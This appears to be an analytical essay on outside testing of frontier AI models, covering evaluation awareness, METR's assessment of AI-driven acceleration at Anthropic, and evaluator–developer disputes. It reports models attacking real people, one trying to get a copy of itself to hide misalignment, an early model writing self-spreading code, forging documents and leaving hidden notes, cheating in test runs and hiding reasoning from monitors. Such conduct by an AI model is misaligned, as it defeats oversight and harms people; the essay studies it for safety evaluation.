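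According to Apollo Research, a misaligned model inside a company might, for example, start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. In the second case, even a perfect test of the first model just before its release would come too late, because the successor would already be damaged. Apollo also points out that a company's procedures matter as much as the model. An evaluator who has only the finished model cannot tell whether the company monitors every place where staff use it, or what happens when someone raises an alarm.

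Apollo's main evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face. The behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually see a model, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Tests tied to a release also miss models that a company keeps for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

This argument is strongest for risks that come from the model or from its use inside the company. The risk that a member of the public might use a model to make a biological weapon mostly begins at release, so testing shortly before then is well timed. Theft is the main exception, because someone could steal a model's weights while the company was still working on it.

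Testing earlier has a drawback too, because a model can change a good deal in its last few weeks of training. An evaluator who starts early may spend most of the time on a version that nobody will use. An early, thorough test followed by a quick check of the final version would reduce the problem. SecureBio tested two successive checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, which is a small example of this approach.

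METR has tried another partial solution, which is to make each evaluation cover some later models too. In its GPT-5 report, METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were also unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. Three months later, it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a small improvement, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. A forecast like this gives some reassurance about the unreleased models a company uses in the meantime. However, it applies only while progress stays gradual and the company does not significantly change its training methods, and outsiders would normally need the company to tell them about such a change.

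Outsiders who want to examine earlier stages directly have to work inside the company, as Apollo Research has begun to do at OpenAI.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a problem at any stage of development. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations assess what a model is inclined to do, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could easily pass.

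Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and suppose it suspects 96% of tests. It would then misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. An evaluator who ran 500 of them would expect to see one case instead of 25, and might easily dismiss it as a glitch. As with poor elicitation, repeating the same test would help little, since another 500 runs would add only about one more case.

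That is a worst case, and the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved this way. A model can notice a test and carry on as usual. It might also suspect it is being tested all the time, even when working for real customers, in which case its behaviour in tests could still be typical. To interpret the figure, evaluators would need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and whether it behaves differently when it does.

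The British institute's hacking exercise in July showed that a model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

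Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat terrible behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this, because a model that concludes on poor grounds that it is in a simulation could conclude the same during real work. The results therefore weaken developers' common excuse that the model knew nobody would get hurt.

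Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in these tests, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they had recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research raised a similar concern in 2025 about the low deception rates it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who sees only a model's outputs would see the same good behaviour under both explanations.

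When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

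If misbehaviour falls, evaluators need evidence of whether training removed the cause or taught the model to hide it. METR considers this impossible to establish in an ordinary test before release. It would take deep access to the company's internal systems. White-box tools might also help, because an evaluator could look for signs of deception in the model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes.

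A model's ability to recognise a test is less of an obstacle to measuring what it can do, but it still matters because the model could deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge. This would lower e in the detection model. Evaluators can respond by fine-tuning the model on the task or by reading its reasoning for signs that it is holding back, as METR did with GPT-5. Both methods require access that a developer may not provide.

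### Limits that developers share

Developers have full access to their models and can start testing early, so an outside evaluator with ten days and API access is at a disadvantage. But a launch date that shortens the outsider's testing also puts pressure on the company's own testers, as the *Financial Times* reported about OpenAI.

Cheating by the model affects any evaluator who uses the same kind of task. If OpenAI had run METR's tests itself, it would have faced the same choice between 11 hours and 270 hours. It could have retrained the model to cheat less and tested again, but that would have produced a different model, which might only have learned to hide its cheating better. A developer's staff can probably achieve a higher e than outsiders can, but they cannot know how close it is to 100%.

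Models can also recognise developers' own tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a fake environment, such as a tool responding oddly, can reveal the test. OpenAI therefore does more than run fixed tests. It also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work largely avoids the problem of artificial tests, but an outsider who gets access just before release cannot do it.

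Much of this monitoring relies on models continuing to reason in text that people or other AI systems can follow. Since May 2026, the British institute has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If that continues, developers will find it harder to trust what they see in real use, and outside evaluators will lose the reasoning traces that made METR's evaluation of GPT-5 more convincing than its earlier ones.

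## The dispute over how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic had already assessed this in its August risk report, using a threshold from its safety framework. METR applied the same threshold with access to much of the company's internal evidence, which makes the two judgments directly comparable. Both sides' figures were close to the threshold, so the verdict depended heavily on how to interpret the threshold.

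### What the threshold requires

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on July 8, the company explains that it watches AI research closely because faster progress there could make all the other threats develop very quickly. It considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The dispute with METR concerns the other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" and which has two conditions:

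- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate they would without significant help from AI. It compares the current pace with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

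Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling in speed, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. The policy does not specify how confident the company must be about the doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, which a doubled rate would achieve in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years' worth of improvement.

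Doubling the rate of progress is therefore much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either kind of doubling, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must get a full outside review of any risk report whose redactions would stop a reader from properly assessing its conclusions. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on the risk assessment. The company therefore avoids compulsory outside review if it judges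 itself to be below the threshold, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one. Mowshowitz noted in August on his blog, thezvi, that the Trust had not done so.

### METR's review of the February report

METR had already examined Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

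That evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer.

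A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 15 employees are asked whether a model could do a colleague's job, and all of them say no. Even if they were chosen at random, up to about 18% of all staff could still believe the model is capable of it. If one of the 15 had left the question blank, that person might have been the only one to say yes, and the company would have wrongly reported that everyone surveyed agreed.

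METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. The "dramatic acceleration" test covers this possibility, which became the main subject of METR's work in the autumn.

METR accepted the February report's conclusion about risk because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluation results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. The report alone gave readers no good way to tell whether its conclusion was correct.

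Anthropic planned to change the public report, so METR also published an updated review that anticipated the changes. In this version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Two versions of the August report

The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2 so far.

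*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

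Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its best estimate, which was below 2, but a reader would not have guessed that the company considered the threshold plausibly crossed. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any method for measuring AI progress. The private version was more informative for deciding whether the company needed stronger safeguards, and outsiders learned what it contained only because Anthropic had allowed METR to read it.

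### What METR measured

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. It did not ask for or get a chance to try these models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Still, Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

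The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. They rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

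The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other analysis choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the statistics alone give little reason to prefer 1.9 to some of the other values.

Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would make the later growth look greater than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

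Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to claim that capabilities jumped once, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise improved at the usual pace. Someone looking only at the public models could still make that claim. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from roughly 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

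Both explanations could still be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A one-time jump at Mythos followed by a faster trend fit the data quite well, with the new trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. One reader's refit is weaker evidence than METR's analysis, but it shows that part of the 1.9 could come from an event that will not recur.

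METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic's threshold, however, refers to capabilities in general, and a model that gets better at problems with checkable answers may improve less at deciding which experiments are worth running.

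METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In a separate review, also published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because models that pose little risk themselves can still speed up research, which leaves less time to prepare for the more dangerous models that follow.

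### How the baseline changes the verdict

METR's ratio depends as much on Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement as on its current one. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly, but METR's published ratio uses the trend over a fixed 19-month period. METR noted that Anthropic had improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025. If the company's fastest earlier stretch was faster than the 19-month trend, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's. But AI may already have been helping noticeably by 2025, and removing that help from the baseline would raise the ratio.

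Rough arithmetic shows how sensitive the result is to the earlier rate of progress. dprkay takes the recent trend in METR's graph to be about 29 AECI points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier rate of about 15.3 points a year. The table changes only the earlier rate, keeping the recent rate at 29 and the width of METR's interval in proportion.

| Earlier rate, points a year | Ratio | Approximate interval | Crossed if the best estimate must be above 2? | Crossed if 2 cannot be ruled out? |
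|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.2 | 1.8–3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 15.3 (implied by METR's ratio) | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 | No | Yes |
| 18 | 1.6 | 1.3–2.4 | No | Yes |
| 22 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.9 | No | No |

An earlier rate of 14.5 points, only about 5% below the one METR's ratio implies, would have brought the best estimate to exactly 2.

The policy also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This could be a harder test, because the company has more staff and computing power than it did in 2024 and might have improved faster anyway. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. If the other 20% would have happened regardless, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.18 times the old one. Its actual pace, 1.9 times the old one, would then be about 1.6 times its pace without AI. To reach 2 on this measure, Anthropic would need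 to improve about 2.7 times as fast as it used to.

Benzinga describes Anthropic's August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's headline compares two periods. This difference may explain part of the apparent disagreement. Research could be going less than twice as fast as it would without AI even if models were improving twice as fast as before.

### How sure the company has to be

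Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on the decision rule. If the best estimate must exceed 2, neither METR's 1.9 nor Anthropic's 1.97 crosses it. If the threshold counts as crossed unless the company can rule out a doubling, METR's result crosses it, because its interval extends to 2.8. If the company requires proof of a doubling, the whole interval must be above 2, and METR's result doesn't cross the threshold because its interval starts at 1.5.

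These rules can lead to different conclusions for a long time. With an interval as wide as METR's, the most cautious rule would take effect when the best estimate reached about 1.4, and the strictest would not take effect until it reached about 2.5. If 1.9 is the middle of the plausible values, the interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was already above 2.

Anthropic did not choose a rule in advance. The words "observe or expect" most naturally refer to a best estimate, which favours the company's August conclusion. But "expect" could cover a doubling that has not happened yet, and a company whose speed-up is still rising towards 2x might reasonably expect one. METR's word "plausible" implies a lower standard of proof than the policy sets for the doubling, so METR's finding does not by itself show that Anthropic misapplied its policy.

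A good argument for using the lower standard anyway is that acting too early would only require Anthropic to do some security work and undergo an outside review, while acting too late could leave it unprepared for much stronger models.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. Its 80% figure was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

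Anthropic's productivity statistics are impressive but hard to convert into a rate of progress. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used the figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagreed.

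Even if that estimate was right, it would not have put Anthropic over the threshold. In a simple model described by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, making researchers four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they improve algorithms. Algorithms are also only one source of progress, alongside the computing power used for training.

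Suppose each source normally supplies half of the progress, and AI affects only the algorithms. Doubling researchers' output would then speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.4 times and overall progress by only about 1.2 times. Doubling the overall pace would require tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, which would take a ninefold increase in researchers' output. Cotra thinks the required increase may now be nearer tenfold, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster and each new improvement takes more work.

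Informal polls of Anthropic's staff on the messaging service Slack gave strikingly similar results. On average, staff said the company's best internal AI model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Under the same simple model, this would make overall progress about 2.2 times faster. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls share some weaknesses with the survey METR criticised in May, and how much faster people feel they work is a poor guide to how soon the company finishes a better model.

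Tadepalli (2026) made a stronger challenge to the 80% figure on November 28, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out growth in training compute, which is different from the compute used to test ideas.

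The argument uses an equation that weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45, so if both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the improvement. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives about 44%, which is one way to arrive at a share below half.

A share of 44% might still make the doubling "substantially attributable" to AI, as the policy's second condition requires, but the first condition would be harder to meet. If the other 56% of the acceleration would have happened without AI, Anthropic's current pace would be only about 1.3 times what it would otherwise expect. However, Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that it bought extra compute. Anthropic might also have bought it because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, in which case it would be odd to count the purchase as an independent cause.

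### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

The week METR published its findings, Anthropic filed documents for its planned public share sale. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This was a considerable change from August, when the company had said only that it had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR thought the company had plausibly passed the same point by July 15.

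The filing suggests that a developer may not always benefit from judging its AI to be below the threshold. Crossing it brings extra obligations, but investors may be attracted to a company whose product speeds up its own improvement. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose possible risks when they sell shares. The phrase "may imminently meet" can appeal to investors and disclose the risk without committing Anthropic to the safeguards that apply once it determines that it has crossed the threshold.

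Cotra went further than METR. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her reading is reasonable if METR's overall judgment of "about twice" counts as an observed doubling. It is weaker if based only on the published AECI figure, and weaker still if the comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI.

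Anthropic did not immediately comment when reporters asked about METR's findings (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, later replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish is one of the two people who make the final decision on Anthropic's risk assessments, so his uncertainty matters more than an ordinary employee's would. That uncertainty is closer to the private August report than to the public one.

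McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same competitive reasons Anthropic had given METR. METR reported these reasons without endorsing them, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Outsiders can examine the AECI scores and fit their own trends to them, as dprkay did. But according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Without those reasons, outsiders cannot properly test the 80% figure, which bears on both conditions of the threshold. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to Mowshowitz.

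Mowshowitz infers from METR's report that the redacted evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published figures. He may be right, since METR found the redacted material more informative, but METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, but he also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

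## Other cases where outside evaluators disagreed with developers

METR and Anthropic differed over research speed largely because the threshold could be read in more than one way. In most of the other documented disagreements, outsiders accepted a developer's conclusion but criticised the argument for it, opposed the release of a particular version, published a score that seemed at odds with the developer's decision, or explained a change in a model's behaviour differently. Each type of dispute needs different evidence to settle it.

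| What was disputed | Case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The argument for a conclusion that both sides accept | METR on Anthropic's sabotage and misalignment reports | Better evidence or a revised argument |
| Why newer models behave better | UK AISI and Anthropic on the successors to Claude Mythos 5 | Measuring whether a model acts differently when it suspects a test |
| Whether to release a particular version | Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4 | Repeating the tests on the version that the developer releases |
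| What a score means for a threshold | SecureBio's virology test and OpenAI's o3 | A trial of whether novices do better with the model |
| How capable and how safe a model is, when its developer has published little | CAISI on DeepSeek's models | Tests that anyone can rerun on the downloaded model |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In its sabotage risk reports, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own initiative against people's wishes. A model might, for example, slow down safety research or poison the training data of later models. METR has reviewed two of these reports, and in October 2026 it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's broader risk report. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but found weaknesses in how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

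In the first report, from October 2025, Bowman and colleagues concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. They gave three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the first reason and mostly accepts the other two.

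METR objected mainly to the second reason. Anthropic expected a model with a hidden motive to reveal it somewhere in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might learn never to write such motives down, especially if training had penalised it for doing so. A model would probably need written reasoning to plan an elaborate act of sabotage, but it might need none to notice that it was being tested and behave well. In that case, Anthropic's tests of the model's inclinations would be less reassuring than the company believed. METR still thought significant hidden misalignment was unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

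METR's questions also uncovered a mistake. In its answers to an assurance checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5, Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked more closely at information it already had, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake mattered because a model that was punished in training for incriminating reasoning may look innocent when it isn't.

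METR was less successful at checking the other answers. It arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to check whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

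An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic's team said it largely agreed with METR's review and with a separate internal one, though it did not endorse every concern. The team thought more discussion could have resolved some disagreements.

METR was more critical of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it received in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low. Its two major objections are that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial, and that Anthropic's assessment missed minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so it might have missed worse. In its own tests METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with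 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way in both models. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. This was the only major claim in the two sabotage reviews that METR did not at least mostly accept.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered yes, with three calling it likely and two saying it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

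The five may have misunderstood the question. But METR describes a follow-up only with the people who had said yes, so Anthropic would not have caught anyone who had said no because of a similar misunderstanding. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 people the clarified question, preferably without telling them how it had interpreted their first answers.

METR and Anthropic settled some of METR's smaller objections in private correspondence. Anthropic also told METR that one of its own experiments, on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

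Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. METR kept its criticisms of the survey and of the tests' artificial scenarios.

### A reassuring record with an incident missing

In its summary of the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

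When METR and Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, neither knew about one of the four break-ins that Anthropic described in September 2026. An early version of the model had gained access to a real outside system in January during a misconfigured cybersecurity test. The break-in would have been relevant to whether Opus 4.6 respected limits, though METR's statement about public use was still correct because the break-in happened in testing.

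In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be more credible. After discovering the January incident in August 2026, Anthropic ran a much wider search. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude examine, and the search found no other case as serious. This is better evidence than the absence of known incidents was in March, although it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by Anthropic's own models.

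Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report for METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers with only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they would struggle to find an error like the one about training pressure in 2025, which METR found by asking for information the report did not contain.

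Tests of the models' inclinations were still part of the argument METR reviewed. In its August report, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that its models had severe, unnoticed misalignment that widely affected their behaviour. These were its alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an examination of how it had trained the current models. Even if the models recognised every test, the last three reasons would remain, so METR's objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

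### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed on a similar question in October 2026, when both published analyses of the hacking exercise in which AI agents had acted against real people. They agreed on the basic facts. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

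Anthropic and the institute also gave compatible explanations for the better behaviour of newer models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that improved training might have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the models had recognised they were being tested. They disagree about how much a developer may conclude from the improvement.

Anthropic has since published evidence that recognising a test can affect what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviewed transcripts of automated audits using tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it had made. Mythos 5.2 reached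 that score in 43% of transcripts. Among earlier models, Opus 5.5 reached it in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

This supports METR's objection from the spring but does not show how serious the problem is. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might do something reckless because it believes nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did. cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A useful experiment would suppress the model's recognition of the test and rerun the same scenarios. If the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

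### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. Apollo gave this advice because the model schemed and deceived so often in tests where deceiving people would help it achieve a goal. The model had tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic included Apollo's findings in the system card it published with the finished model that May.

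Anthropic did not release that version. It said that early versions had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. It restored the examples and concluded from its own tests that the problem was largely fixed in the finished model. Apollo's advice therefore did not apply to the released model, and the two organisations may not have disagreed about that model.

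However, the evidence that Anthropic's repair had worked came mainly from Anthropic itself. Training might only have hidden the problem, so the best check would have been for Apollo to test the finished model, preferably in situations Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic could reasonably object that the model had stopped obeying harmful instructions of all kinds, which is a more general change than learning to pass Apollo's tests.

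METR's first sabotage review provided some outside evidence five months later. METR received permission to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had observed. It also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions and how well the company's remedies had worked. Anthropic supplied evidence on both, and METR later agreed that the released model posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage. That supports the decision to release it, but METR reviewed evidence and did not repeat Apollo's tests. Its conclusion also relied partly on Opus 4's limited abilities, so it doesn't rule out that the model deceived people more often than it should.

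The case also shows a benefit of testing early checkpoints, a practice that is often criticized. The early version behaved worse than the finished one, and testing it gave Anthropic a warning while the company could still change the model. An evaluator who saw only the final checkpoint might have found less to worry about and had no time to get anything changed.

### The virology test and OpenAI's o3

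OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 after deciding that the model did not reach its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. But OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

Within days, SecureBio and its research partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, designed to be hard to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and o3 scored about 44%. It outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each was given.

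The score does not directly contradict OpenAI's decision, because the test measures knowledge and the threshold refers to help for novices. But the two are closely related, because laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks do not explain, and a novice usually needs an experienced colleague to work out what went wrong. A model that can diagnose such problems better than most virologists could take that colleague's place.

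There are also good reasons to hesitate before treating the score as proof. The test clearly describes the problem, often with an image, whereas a novice may not notice the important detail or know how to describe it. The novice also has to carry out the advice by hand, so a model could give excellent answers to every question and still be of limited use to someone who contaminates the samples.

OpenAI's later decisions were closer to the more pessimistic interpretation. In June 2025, the company said it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software, as High for biological risk, and in August it did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model. It described the July decision as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

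The newer systems were more capable than o3, and OpenAI also required less proof before treating them as High, so the change was not necessarily an admission that it had been wrong about o3. OpenAI had asked whether the evidence showed that o3 had crossed the threshold, but it acted on ChatGPT agent because it could not be confident that the system had not crossed it. If OpenAI had applied the second standard in April, the virology score would have been a strong reason to classify o3 as High too.

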